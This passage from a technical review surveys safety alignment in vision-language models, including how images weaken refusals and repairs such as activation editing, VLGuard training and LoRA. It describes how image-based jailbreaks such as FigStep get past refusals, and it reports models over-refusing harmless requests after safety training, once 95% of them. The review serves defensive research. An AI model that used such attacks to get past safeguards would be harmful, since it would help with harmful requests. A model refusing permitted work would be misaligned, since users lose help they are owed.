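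They present this as evidence about which weights changed, but they compared activations. Each layer builds on the ones before it, so small weight changes in early layers can add up to a large difference in later activations. Low similarity at layer 10 therefore doesn't mean that layer 10's own weights changed much.

Freezing some layers during visual training is a more direct test. In the table from Lee, Kim and colleagues, the first two results columns show the percentage of harmful requests the model answered, and the last shows its accuracy on general questions about images.

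| Frozen layers | Harmful, text only | Harmful, with images | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only version that helped, and it did not reduce general accuracy. The number of frozen layers cannot explain the benefit, since freezing the 17 upper layers made text refusals slightly worse. Still, this model answered about four times as many harmful text requests as the original Llama-2 Chat, and the improvement with images was small, possibly in part because frozen layers still receive altered activations from the trainable layers before them.

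A second repair averages the weights of two models. Both start from the adapted Llama-2. One gets further training on VLGuard's safety examples (θ_safe) and the other on ordinary conversations about images (θ_chat). The merged weights are

θ = 0.4·θ_safe + 0.6·θ_chat

The merged model answered 0.3% of harmful text requests and 0.7% of harmful requests with images, and its general accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 64.3% for the adapted model. With Vicuna, the same procedure reduced harmful answers to about 1%, but general accuracy fell much more, from 61.1% to 49.4%. Merging also adds new safety behaviour from VLGuard, so its success doesn't show that the original refusals were still there to recover.

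### A blank image is enough

The other two brackets come from *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, by Liu, Shang and colleagues. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions paired with harmless photos. The model can answer every question without the photo. The table gives the percentage of answers that an AI judge rated unsafe.

| Input to LLaVA-1.5 | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
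|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Question and written caption | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Question and blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 |
| Question and photo with noise | 57.2 | 32.9 |
| Question and original photo | 61.5 | 31.8 |

A blank image raised the smaller model's unsafe rate by 55 points, and replacing it with the real photo added fewer than five more. The larger model's unsafe rate was lower with the real photo than with the blank image. Each model had the same weights in every row, so damage to the weights alone cannot explain the jump. The effect was smaller on a set of 330 jailbreak prompts, where the smaller model's unsafe rate rose from 12.7% with the prompt alone to 23.9% with a blank image.

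Liu, Shang and colleagues suggest that image inputs push the language model's activations outside the range its safety training prepared it for. When they plotted the activations at the last input position, text-only inputs and inputs with images formed separate clusters. These clusters would appear even if the shift did not affect refusals, so the researchers also tried to reverse the shift.

Their method, CMRM, measures the activation h for the question alone and for the question with a blank image. It then adds the difference to the activation for the real input:

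h′ = h_image + α·(h_text − h_blank)

With α = 1, this subtracts the estimated effect of having an image and leaves the effect of its content. One version uses a single direction for a whole dataset, and the other computes a new difference for each question. The first lowered the smaller LLaVA's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 5.4%, and the second lowered it to 3.2%. Accuracy on science questions fell from 68.0% to 65.9% with the first and 66.1% with the second.

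CMRM worked best when it changed every layer. With the dataset-wide direction, correcting all 32 layers left 4.3% of answers unsafe in a separate test, while correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.9%. Setting the correction strength α well above 1 pushes the activations so far that the model malfunctions.

### Is the shift really about images?

Another possible explanation for CMRM's success is that it simply pushes the model towards a refusal. For a harmful question, LLaVA usually refuses when it receives only text and often complies when it also receives a blank image. The difference between the two activations, which CMRM adds, therefore reflects refusing versus complying as well as text versus image.

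Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, provide a useful check. They retested CMRM on LLaVA-1.6-7B with MM-SafetyBench, where it reduced successful attacks only from 38.9% to 25.0%. They attribute the weak result to the size of the shift, which varies between inputs, so that no fixed α suits them all. Their own method removes the shift's main directions altogether:

h′ = (I − V·Vᵀ)·h

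The method subtracts V·Vᵀ·h, the part of the activation h that lies along the 32 directions in V. These directions account for most of the difference between inputs with and without a blank image. After the subtraction, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time on MM-SafetyBench and 5.5% on HADES, which was not used to estimate the directions. The score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, rose from 41.9 to 44.0.

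The method changes only the final layer's activation at the last input position. This change comes too late to alter how the model processes the request, and it directly affects only the first token of the answer. A first token such as "Sorry" can still determine much of what follows.

Han and colleagues usually estimated the directions from a mixture of harmful requests and general questions, but they also tried each source separately. Directions from harmful requests alone reduced the attack success rate from 38.6% to 7.1%, while directions from general questions alone reduced it only to 36.5%. If adding an image weakened refusals through the same shift for every question, directions from general questions should have worked nearly as well.

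Some evidence supports a common shift. The main directions from the two sources were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, and pushing activations further along either one made the model less safe. The general questions were also a narrow sample, since they all required a yes-or-no answer. Most plausibly, images do displace the activations, but the successful repairs depend heavily on a component specific to harmful requests. A developer who calibrates such a repair only on harmless data will probably see little benefit.

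Beyond LLaVA, Han and colleagues report clear safety gains for Qwen2.5-VL and InstructBLIP, although InternVL2.5 improved mainly in general ability.

### Training image activations to match text

Activation edits correct the shift each time the model runs, whereas Xu and colleagues tried to prevent it during training. They had found that LLaVA-1.6, built on the language model Mistral-7B, refused to describe 52% of written scenes involving guns but only 2% of equivalent images. For knives, Qwen-VL-Chat's refusal rate fell from 89% with text to 5% with images.

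The researchers located the layers involved in refusal by converting each layer's activation into predictions for the next word. When the model was about to refuse, words such as "sorry" began to gain probability faster than any others at particular layers. Hiding the sensitive words from the model at those layers reduced refusals more than hiding them at other layers. Images and matching captions had quite different activations in those same layers. Adding the caption's average activation to the image's activations made the model refuse more images, especially when the researchers added it in those layers.

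Their repair, text-guided alignment (TGA), adds a term to the usual training loss. For each training image, another model writes a caption, and a search system retrieves a loosely related text. If Iⱼ, Cⱼ and Rⱼ are the average activations at layer j for the image, caption and retrieved text, the added loss is

L = Σⱼ { −cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ) + log[1 + exp(cos(Rⱼ, Cⱼ) − cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ))] }

The first term pulls the image's activations towards those of its caption. The second penalises the model if the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is. This stops the image's activations from merely copying those of the retrieved text, which describes a similar but different scene.

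Low similarity between images and words did little harm to grounding in earlier experiments, but those experiments compared the projector's output with word vectors. TGA compares activations throughout the language model, where a refusal learned from text might well depend on images and words having similar activations.

The table shows the percentage of inputs that each model refused to describe.

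| Scene | Mistral, text | LLaVA-1.6, image | TGA, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 27.5 | 1.1 | 20.7 |
| Blood | 12.3 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 |
| Alcohol | 32.5 | 0.3 | 17.9 |
| Cigarettes | 22.6 | 0.2 | 17.3 |
| Guns | 52.5 | 2.0 | 30.8 |
| Knives | 45.9 | 1.2 | 29.4 |

Without any safety training on images, TGA recovered between 53% and 77% of Mistral's refusal rate on text. Its scores on general benchmarks were close to those of a LLaVA model with the same language model and training data. On POPE's random questions, for instance, TGA scored 87.6 and the LLaVA model scored 87.3.

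Refusing to describe a bottle of beer is hardly an improvement for most users, so these rates are better evidence that refusals transfer from text to images than that the model became safer. The search collection also included 5,000 harmful texts, and the model can receive retrieved text along with the image, so some refusals may be reactions to the text. That cannot be the whole explanation, because TGA without retrieved text was still safer than LLaVA-1.5, and giving LLaVA-1.5 such text did not make it much safer.

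TGA aims to change how images enter the language model. Its first training stage updated only the projector, but its second updated all the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much updating the projector alone could have achieved.

### Where a safety verdict forms

Some requests are dangerous only in combination with the image. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) built pairs of such cases that differ in one detail. In one pair, the photo shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and the user asks either "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In others, the image changes and the question stays the same, such as whether a dish is suitable for someone with a peanut allergy.

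They asked three models to classify each combination as safe or unsafe, then copied activations from the safe case into the unsafe one at a single layer. The effect of the copy is

R = (P_copied − P_unsafe) ÷ (P_safe − P_unsafe)

where P is the probability of a "safe" verdict. R is 0 if copying changes nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the verdict for the safe case.

In early layers, copying the activation of the changed word had an effect close to 1, while copying that of the last input token had almost none. In later layers, this reversed. Copying activations from the changed part of an image produced a similar pattern, but with a weaker effect in early layers. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues define the handoff layer as the first layer where copying the last token's activation has an average effect above 0.5.

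| Model | Number of layers | Handoff, changed word | Handoff, changed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

Within each model, the handoff came at nearly the same layer for words and images, but across models that layer ranged from 54% to 70% of the way through. A developer who wants to edit safety verdicts would have to find this layer again for each model. An edit made before the handoff must reach the activations that hold the relevant evidence. After the handoff, editing the last token is enough, and a direction averaged over other pairs worked about as well as an exact copy.

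An edit of that kind can change a verdict without making it more accurate. A simple classifier applied to the last token at the handoff predicted each model's own verdict on the image pairs with 88% to 97% accuracy. It predicted the correct verdict much less accurately because it reproduced the model's mistakes.

The study measured yes-or-no judgements rather than refusals, and a model can recognise a danger and still answer the request. It also copied activations only for pairs that the model had classified correctly, which left 15 to 36 pairs per test. The results suggest where a correction might act, but the study did not test one.

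### Safety depends on the encoder layer too

LLaVA normally takes its image features from the second-to-last layer of the vision encoder. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) took them from other layers and paired harmless images with harmful questions. The model became more likely to give harmful answers, even though the encoder's weights and the questions stayed the same. The table shows the average attack success rate on 100 image-question pairs, before and after a repair.

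| Source of the features | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Middle layers | 70.0% | 47.5% |
| Late layers | 48.5% | 21.3% |

The difference between early and late layers was much smaller on another set of questions, at 53.8% and 48.6%, so its size is uncertain. Bachu and colleagues' explanation, similar to Liu, Shang and colleagues', is that the language model never received features from these layers in training, and its refusals do not extend reliably to unfamiliar inputs.

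The finding matters more to developers than to ordinary users, who cannot choose the encoder layer. Developers who shorten the encoder to save time, or combine features from several layers, could weaken refusals in a model that had passed its safety tests.

The repair used reinforcement learning to train the language model, rewarding safe answers to the unfamiliar features, while the encoder and projector stayed frozen. Average accuracy on general image questions fell only slightly, from 48.7% to 48.2%. Training the language model can therefore help correct a fault that appears when developers change the encoder's output.

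### Which cause each location can treat

If visual training weakens a model's refusals of text-only requests, only a change to the language model can restore them. Developers can prevent this by keeping the language model frozen during visual training, but its refusals may still weaken when the input includes an image.

The encoder is also an unlikely place to repair the shift in activations. A blank image causes most of the effect in LLaVA, and if the encoder represents that image correctly, there is no encoder error to correct. The projector is a better candidate because it produces the vectors that the language model receives for an image. TGA's results are consistent with this idea, but testing it properly would require training only the projector and measuring refusals.

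Activation edits can correct the shift without retraining, but they can only make the multimodal model as safe with images as it is with text alone. LLaVA refused nearly all VLSafe questions without an image, so CMRM had safe behaviour to restore. Lee, Kim and colleagues' adapted Llama-2 answered 54.4% of harmful text requests, so it would still be unsafe if its responses to images matched its responses to text. That model needs a change to the language model's weights, by protecting some layers during visual training, merging in a safer model or adding safety training.

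Repairs that recover text refusals are not enough when the danger lies in the combination of image and question. "Can I serve these to someone with a peanut allergy?" is a harmless sentence, so the text-only model has no refusal to transfer. The three models in Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' study separated the safe and unsafe versions of only 15 to 25 of the 60 image pairs. To correct the rest, a developer would have to improve the model's judgement of what the image and question mean together.

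## Does safety training of the language model carry over to images?

Safety training can make a language model refuse harmful requests that reach it through an image, but the effect depends heavily on the training examples. Refusals learned from text alone have carried over almost completely in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Training on images works more reliably against known attacks, though it can make a model refuse harmless requests, in one case 95% of them.

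Text-only training helps least when the image and the text are harmful only when combined. A model that refuses a request in words may also still comply when the user asks it to point at something in the image.

### The case for text-only training

The language model generates the answer from whatever the encoder and projector pass on. If it has been trained not to explain how to build a bomb, it should refuse whether the request is typed, written inside a photo, or split between a picture of a bomb and the question "How do I make this?" Text is also much easier to collect than images paired with text, and takes much less compute to train on.

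Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, tested this idea on two 7-billion-weight LLaVA models. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted answers, and updated only the language model, through LoRA. Training minimises

L = −0.5·L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is the usual training loss on a harmful answer, and its minus sign means that training makes this answer less likely. L_refuse is the loss on a refusal to the same request. L_keep measures how far the model's predictions on harmless questions have moved from the original model's.

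The text-only version used written harmful requests. The image version used FigStep, an attack that shows the harmful request as text in an image and asks the model to fill in the steps. For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, once with FigStep and once with JailBreakV, a collection of attacks from eight sources. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against LLaVA-1.5, as judged by Llama Guard, for written requests and two sets of image attacks.

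| Training | Written requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV | Accuracy on VQAv2 | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 | 68.2 | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 68.5 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, FigStep | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 66.4 | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 | 67.9 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning, JailBreakV | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 68.5 | 14.3 |

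Text-only unlearning gave the lowest rates in every column and took less than a sixth as long as unlearning with images. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that image data add no benefit, but their comparison can't establish this because, as they acknowledge, the written requests covered many more kinds of harm than FigStep. When the image data were broad, as in the last row, even ordinary fine-tuning came within half a point of text-only unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces. They did not try unlearning with the broad image data. A safer conclusion is that covering many harms matters more than whether the examples contain images.

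Text-only unlearning also made answers to ordinary questions somewhat worse, as scored by a model that predicts human preferences. Scores fell from 0.49 to 0.31 on written questions and from −0.31 to −0.48 on questions about images. The study did not test harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so it would have missed an increase in refusals of them.

### Why text-only training sometimes fails

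Zong and colleagues found that safety training on text carried over very little to images. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on written refusals, which reduced the success rate of a text attack from 78.3% to 8.9%. The success rate of FigStep, an image attack, fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%.

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of fine-tuning on the same set of written refusals varied greatly with the base model. The success rate of the FigStep image attack fell from 50.0% to 3.6% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but only from 38.8% to 30.6% for InternVL2.5-8B.

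The harmless examples in the mixture may matter too. Zong and colleagues added 5,000 of LLaVA's ordinary training conversations, most with an image and nearly all with a helpful answer. Only text-only examples in that mixture contained refusals, so the model could learn to answer any request that came with an image. A model could not learn this from Chakraborty and colleagues' text-only version. This explanation is a guess, because neither study varied the harmless examples alone and the two used different training objectives.

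In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated 700 threatening pictures, such as dark surveillance rooms with warning signs, and fine-tuned the language model on 4,200 neutral questions and answers about them, without using any refusals. The average success rate of attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 38.8% to 14.2%. On all four models tested, training with the pictures worked better than training with text-only safety data or a mix of the two.

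Yang and colleagues explain that text training changes only the language model, not the visual pathway. But their method also freezes the encoder and updates only the language model. The advantage of training on images must therefore come from what the language model learns to do with image features. This fits the view that refusals transfer poorly to kinds of input that were missing from training.

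### VLGuard and the claim of almost no cost

VLGuard, Zong and colleagues' own repair, trains the model directly on images. Its training set has 977 harmful images, each with one instruction, and 1,023 harmless images, each with one harmless and one harmful instruction. GPT-4 wrote the instruction-answer pairs, about 3,000 in total. When the image or instruction is harmful, the answer is a refusal that gives a reason.

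A developer can add these pairs to the visual instruction tuning data, where they make up 0.3% of LLaVA-1.5's second stage, or fine-tune a finished model on them along with 5,000 ordinary examples. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B this way took under an hour on two GPUs and cut FigStep's success rate from 90.4% to zero. On VLGuard's test set, the fine-tuned model answered 0.9% of harmful instructions about harmless images, down from 87.5%, and failed to refuse 0.2% of harmful images, down from 72.6%.

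The training also generalised to a kind of harm it didn't cover. A model fine-tuned on 500 images, none of them related to privacy, refused all the privacy-related harmful images in the test. White-box attacks, which use the model's weights, could make the fine-tuned models more harmful again, but these models stayed safer than the originals.

"Almost no cost" referred mainly to helpfulness. LLaVA's average score on image benchmarks rose slightly, from 61.4 to 62.8, and human evaluators had no consistent preference between the old and new answers to harmless requests. But the model refused more of XSTest's safe questions, which are harmless but contain alarming words. The share it accepted fell from 91.2% to 80.8%. Without the 5,000 ordinary examples, that share fell to 41.6% while the image benchmark scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed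 the over-refusal.

### Where the extra refusals come from

In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on VLGuard and found a far worse side effect. The model's refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests designed to detect oversensitive models, rose from 21% to 95%. The 4-billion-weight version's rate rose from 27% to 98%.

The benchmark cannot fully explain the result, because the larger model also failed on ordinary questions. Its average score on five general tests fell from 78.0 to 16.9. On POPE it scored 19.2, far below chance, so most of its replies evidently contained no usable answer. Rong and colleagues attribute the drop to the model no longer answering in the expected format and overfitting to the safety data.

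Qwen3-VL models can perform differently after safety training. After VLGuard training, the Qwen3-VL-8B in Yang and colleagues' comparison scored 51.7 on MM-Vet and refused 9.0% of its harmless questions. Rong and colleagues' model fell from 62.9 to 30.9 on the same benchmark. Both are 8B Qwen3-VL models, but Yang and colleagues used the version that answers without first writing out its reasoning.

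The mix of training data also has a large effect. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, fine-tuned four LLaVA models on VLGuard with and without 5,000 ordinary examples. The model built on Mistral-7B accepted 94.8% of XSTest's safe questions before fine-tuning, 87.6% after fine-tuning with the ordinary examples, and 43.2% after fine-tuning without them. Rong and colleagues describe three passes over the safety data but mention no added ordinary examples, so their model may well have been trained without them.

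When trained on VLGuard alone, Wang and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about five points on science questions, whereas Rong and colleagues' model fell from 91.9% to 5.6%, so a lack of ordinary data would not fully explain the drop. Another likely cause is that VLGuard's answers contain no separate reasoning, so training on them teaches a reasoning model to stop answering in its usual way. Fine-tuning Rong and colleagues' model on safety examples with reasoning did less damage, but it still refused 64% of MOSSBench's requests.

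Ding and colleagues' results also suggest that newer models react more strongly to safety training. They tested safe requests from MSSBench, which pairs the same question with different images to create safe and unsafe situations. After VLGuard training, LLaVA-1.5-13B still handled 95.3% of the safe situations properly, while Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B dropped from over 99% to about 64%. Only a third of the training examples were harmless, compared with about three quarters in Zong and colleagues' recipe.

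The original claim therefore holds reasonably well for LLaVA-1.5 with plenty of ordinary data. It needs to be tested again on newer models, especially those that reason before they answer. These models also have less to gain, since Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking already scored 89 out of 100 for safety against image attacks before any extra training.

### Do the training examples have to be harmful?

Wang and colleagues changed one feature of VLGuard at a time to see which ones mattered. They removed the harmless instructions, swapped the harmful images for random ordinary ones, and replaced the explanations with a one-sentence refusal. MM-SafetyBench attacks still succeeded less than 3% of the time in every case. The success rate of FigStep attacks also stayed near zero, except against one model, where it was 38.4% after the image swap.

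They then trained without any harmful material. They took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced each answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request", and added 5,000 ordinary examples. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the success rate fell from 96.4% to 5.6% for MM-SafetyBench attacks and from 100% to 0.2% for FigStep attacks. The model still accepted 90.4% of XSTest's safe questions.

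Refusals made up 29% of this training mixture. A model that had only learned to refuse at that rate would have answered most of the attacks and refused many ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLaVA could already recognise harmful requests that came with images, but that visual instruction tuning, which contains almost no refusals, had taught it to comply whenever it received an image.

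Another explanation, which fits nearly as well, is that the model learned partly to refuse unfamiliar images. The ordinary examples came from LLaVA's own training data, while the refusals were paired with unfamiliar medical images. The attack images, which display lettering, are also unlike most photos. After the training, the model answered 99.9% of harmless requests from LLaVA's training data but only 88.4% from MMInstruct, a different collection. Wang and colleagues suggest that the medical data contained many requests for image descriptions, which would have taught the model to refuse similar requests elsewhere.

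The method also did little for written requests. It raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe questions from 75.5% to 82.0%, while VLGuard raised it to 96.5%. The share of refusals in the training data had to be large. When Wang and colleagues made medical refusals 2% or 5% of the full visual instruction tuning data, the FigStep attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

### When only the combination is harmful

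In MSSBench's unsafe situations, neither the image nor the question is dangerous separately. Let S be the percentage of safe situations in which the model helps, and U the percentage of unsafe ones in which it warns or declines. A model that is equally cautious in both has S + U = 100, so

D = S + U − 100

measures how well it tells them apart, with 100 as a perfect score. D is calculated here from Ding and colleagues' results.

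| Model | Safety training | S | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 99.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| | Text only | 99.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| | VLGuard | 64.4 | 62.1 | 26.4 |
| | VLGuard with reasoning | 91.2 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | None | 99.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| | Text only | 99.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| | VLGuard | 63.3 | 60.3 | 23.7 |
| | VLGuard with reasoning | 88.3 | 35.4 | 23.8 |

Text-only training had no benefit here, since the written question alone contains nothing to refuse.

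Ding and colleagues argue that VLGuard's higher U comes from refusing most images rather than recognising danger. Judging by D, this seems mostly right, although the models did become somewhat better at telling the situations apart. In the version with reasoning, another model rewrote VLGuard's refusals to explain what made each input unsafe. For InternVL2.5, this left D unchanged and mainly made the model less cautious everywhere.

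The same researchers built MIS, a dataset for harm that depends on several images, in which each example has two images and one instruction. A camera and a bedroom are both harmless, for example, but an instruction that connects them can amount to a request for help with secret filming. For each example, a language model wrote a harmful request involving two objects, replaced their names with phrases such as "the object in the image", and softened the wording. An image generator then drew the objects. Human experts and GPT-4o put examples whose text still revealed dangerous intent into the training set and those with neutral text into the test set.

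The 4,000 training answers describe both images and reason about what the user could do with them before giving a safe response. Ding and colleagues report that fine-tuning InternVL2.5-8B on these examples and 500 ordinary ones greatly reduced attack success on several safety benchmarks and raised average accuracy on five general benchmarks by 0.83%. The test instructions are more innocent than the training ones, so these safety results are better evidence of generalisation than results on similar examples would be.

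Rong and colleagues rewarded the reasoning directly, using reinforcement learning. Their model first judges the image, the text and the combination separately, and then answers or refuses. The reward is

R = F × (0.5·T + 0.5·B)

F is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. T is 0 if the verdict on the combination of image and text is wrong. If that verdict is right, T is 0.5 plus 0.25 for each correct verdict on the image or the text separately. B is 1 if the model reaches the right verdict on the combination and then acts on it, by refusing an unsafe request or answering a safe one.

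For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the safety score on SIUO, where image and text are each safe but their combination is not, rose from 86.5 to 94.3 out of 100. Refusals on MOSSBench went from 21% to 20%, and the average on general tests rose from 78.0 to 78.8. Over-refusal probably did not rise because refusing a safe request earns at most half the full reward, and nothing if the model also misjudges the combination as unsafe. Of the methods compared on that model, this one balanced the three measures best, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the written reasoning.

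Text-only training is a sensible first step when a written version of the request would be clearly harmful, provided the developer then tests the model with images. For questions such as whether a dish is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, the model needs training examples in which the right answer changes with the picture.

### Refusing in words but complying by pointing

Many recent models can answer with coordinates, such as a point or a box around an object, which a robot or a program that operates a computer can act on directly. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether refusals extend to such answers. "Grounding" here means locating something in the image, which this section calls pointing.

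They built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests with the same image and question, one asking for a written answer and the other for a point or box. One question was which object to place on a fast conveyor belt so that it would roll off and injure someone nearby. The model declined to say, but drew a box around an object when asked to locate it. Averaged over five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the refusal rates were:

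| Type of request | Written answer | Pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social bias | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical safety | 43.8% | 12.7% |

VisionReasoner-7B's written reasoning favoured refusal in 64.5% of the social-bias cases, but the model still pointed at someone in over 99%. Instructions in the system prompt did not eliminate this mismatch, even when they gave the model a set of dummy coordinates to use as a refusal.

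Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned only the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B, leaving the encoder and projector frozen. The full training mixture combined refusals in both formats with harmless requests and ordinary pointing tasks. In two other versions, they removed all the safety data in one format. Each pair in the table gives the refusal rates in per cent for pointing, then for written answers.

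| Safety data | Direct harm | Social bias | Physical safety | Harmless requests refused (MOSSBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 / 78.0 | 15.0 / 88.8 | 4.9 / 45.7 | 15.3 |
| Both formats | 96.5 / 92.9 | 92.8 / 93.0 | 68.9 / 79.9 | 24.7 |
| Written only | 1.8 / 86.5 | 0.0 / 88.3 | 3.0 / 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Pointing only | 94.2 / 95.6 | 91.7 / 96.3 | 71.3 / 84.8 | 55.0 |

Safety training on pointing tasks carried over to written answers, but not the reverse. With only written safety data, the model refused even fewer harmful pointing requests than before. The ordinary pointing tasks probably contributed, because every pointing example in the training data then had a compliant answer. The same pattern may have undermined Zong and colleagues' text-only training.

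The written version contained only 20 refusals, while the pointing version contained 100, which weakens the comparison. Shayegani and colleagues reply that 20 were enough to increase written refusals. That makes the number of examples a less likely explanation, but a few hundred varied written refusals might still carry over.

The full mixture transferred well to physical safety, which was absent from the training data, and accuracy on ordinary pointing tasks stayed at about 65%. Its main drawback was that refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. Shayegani and colleagues call this modest compared with the 95% that Rong and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different model versions and training recipes. A model that refuses a quarter of such requests would still frustrate many users.

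Harmless examples also had to be in the right format. When Shayegani and colleagues removed harmless requests for written answers from the training data, the model's refusal rate on MOSSBench reached 55.0%. The model refused every harmless pointing request in the social-bias test when they instead removed the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Does safety training make a model use the image less?

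A model that refuses too often may have stopped using the image, or it may still use the image and refuse anyway. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) examined a related case by asking three models ordinary questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain whenever the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. On VQAv2, the instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate from zero to about 32%.

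To measure the image's influence at layer l, they compared the score z of the first word of the reply with the original image and with a corrupted one:

V = z(original) − z(corrupted)

V stayed clearly above zero when the models abstained, so their replies still depended on the image. This does not prove that the models could have answered correctly, because an image can also affect how likely a refusal is. A second experiment is more convincing. Gupta and Chakraborty estimated the direction in the activations that separates abstaining from answering, and when they suppressed it, the models again gave answers based on the image.

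Because they changed the prompt rather than the weights, their results do not establish what safety training does. Accuracy on visual questions shows no sign of a general loss of vision after careful training. Accuracy stayed at about 68% after Chakraborty and colleagues' text-only unlearning, and the POPE score of Rong and colleagues' model rose from 87.4 to 88.2 after reinforcement learning.

After safety training, refusals can become less sensitive to what the image shows. Ding and colleagues gave their VLGuard-trained Qwen2-VL-7B safe instructions from MSSBench. It refused 32.6% of them with the matching photo, 42.2% with a plain white image and 17.6% with no image. The white image therefore more than doubled refusals of harmless requests compared with no image, whereas in LLaVA without safety training, a blank image had weakened refusals of harmful requests. VLGuard training seems to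 have made this model more cautious simply because an image is present.

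## Does it matter whether the language model is changed through LoRA or in full?

For most safety training, LoRA works nearly as well as full fine-tuning, and the training data matter more than the choice between the two. Attacks sometimes succeed more often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, but LoRA tends to do less damage to other abilities, although the best evidence for this comes from text-only models. It is unclear which method is better for reducing hallucination.

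LoRA's clearest advantage is that developers can keep its added weights, known as an adapter, separate from the model. They can then remove the adapter, or switch it on only when an answer starts to become harmful.

### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

LoRA is a way of changing weights, not another part of the model. For one of the language model's weight matrices, W₀, the corrected version is

W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

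W₀ stays frozen, and training adjusts only the matrices B and A. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is the rank. The constant α sets the strength of the change.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 128, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 128, or about 1.05 million, which is 6.25% as many. At rank 1, they have 8,192.

The rank r also limits the adapter to shifting the layer's output along at most r independent directions, even though B·A has the same dimensions as W₀. Full fine-tuning has no such limit. Sandhu and colleagues used rank 8 for their hallucination adapter.

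A developer merges the adapter by adding (α/r)·B·A to W₀, which leaves the model's size and speed unchanged. If the developer keeps B and A in a separate file, anyone who receives both that file and the original model can run the model alone. A separate safety adapter therefore offers little protection against a user who doesn't want it.

### Why LoRA made LLaVA less safe

Zong and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning on the same visual instruction data, and found that LoRA preserved refusals less well. This might seem surprising, because LoRA changes a model less. Biderman et al. (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, also found that it generally preserves abilities outside the training domain better than full fine-tuning.

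The table shows the percentage of harmful written requests that each model failed to refuse. AdvBench contains plain harmful instructions, and the XSTest figures are for its unsafe questions. The cleaned data leave out the examples that Llama Guard flagged as harmful.

| Model | Training data | AdvBench, full | AdvBench, LoRA | XSTest, full | XSTest, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original | 6.5 | 10.6 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
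| 7B | Cleaned | 5.8 | 6.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| 13B | Original | 2.1 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 14.5 |
| 13B | Cleaned | 1.7 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data and so learned more easily from the few harmful examples. The results on cleaned data mostly fit this. Removing the examples lowered the smaller LoRA model's failures on XSTest by 9.5 points, and the fully fine-tuned one's by 4. The larger model still had a four-point gap on XSTest, but that is only eight questions, and the gap disappeared when the answers were judged by Llama Guard rather than by a list of refusal phrases.

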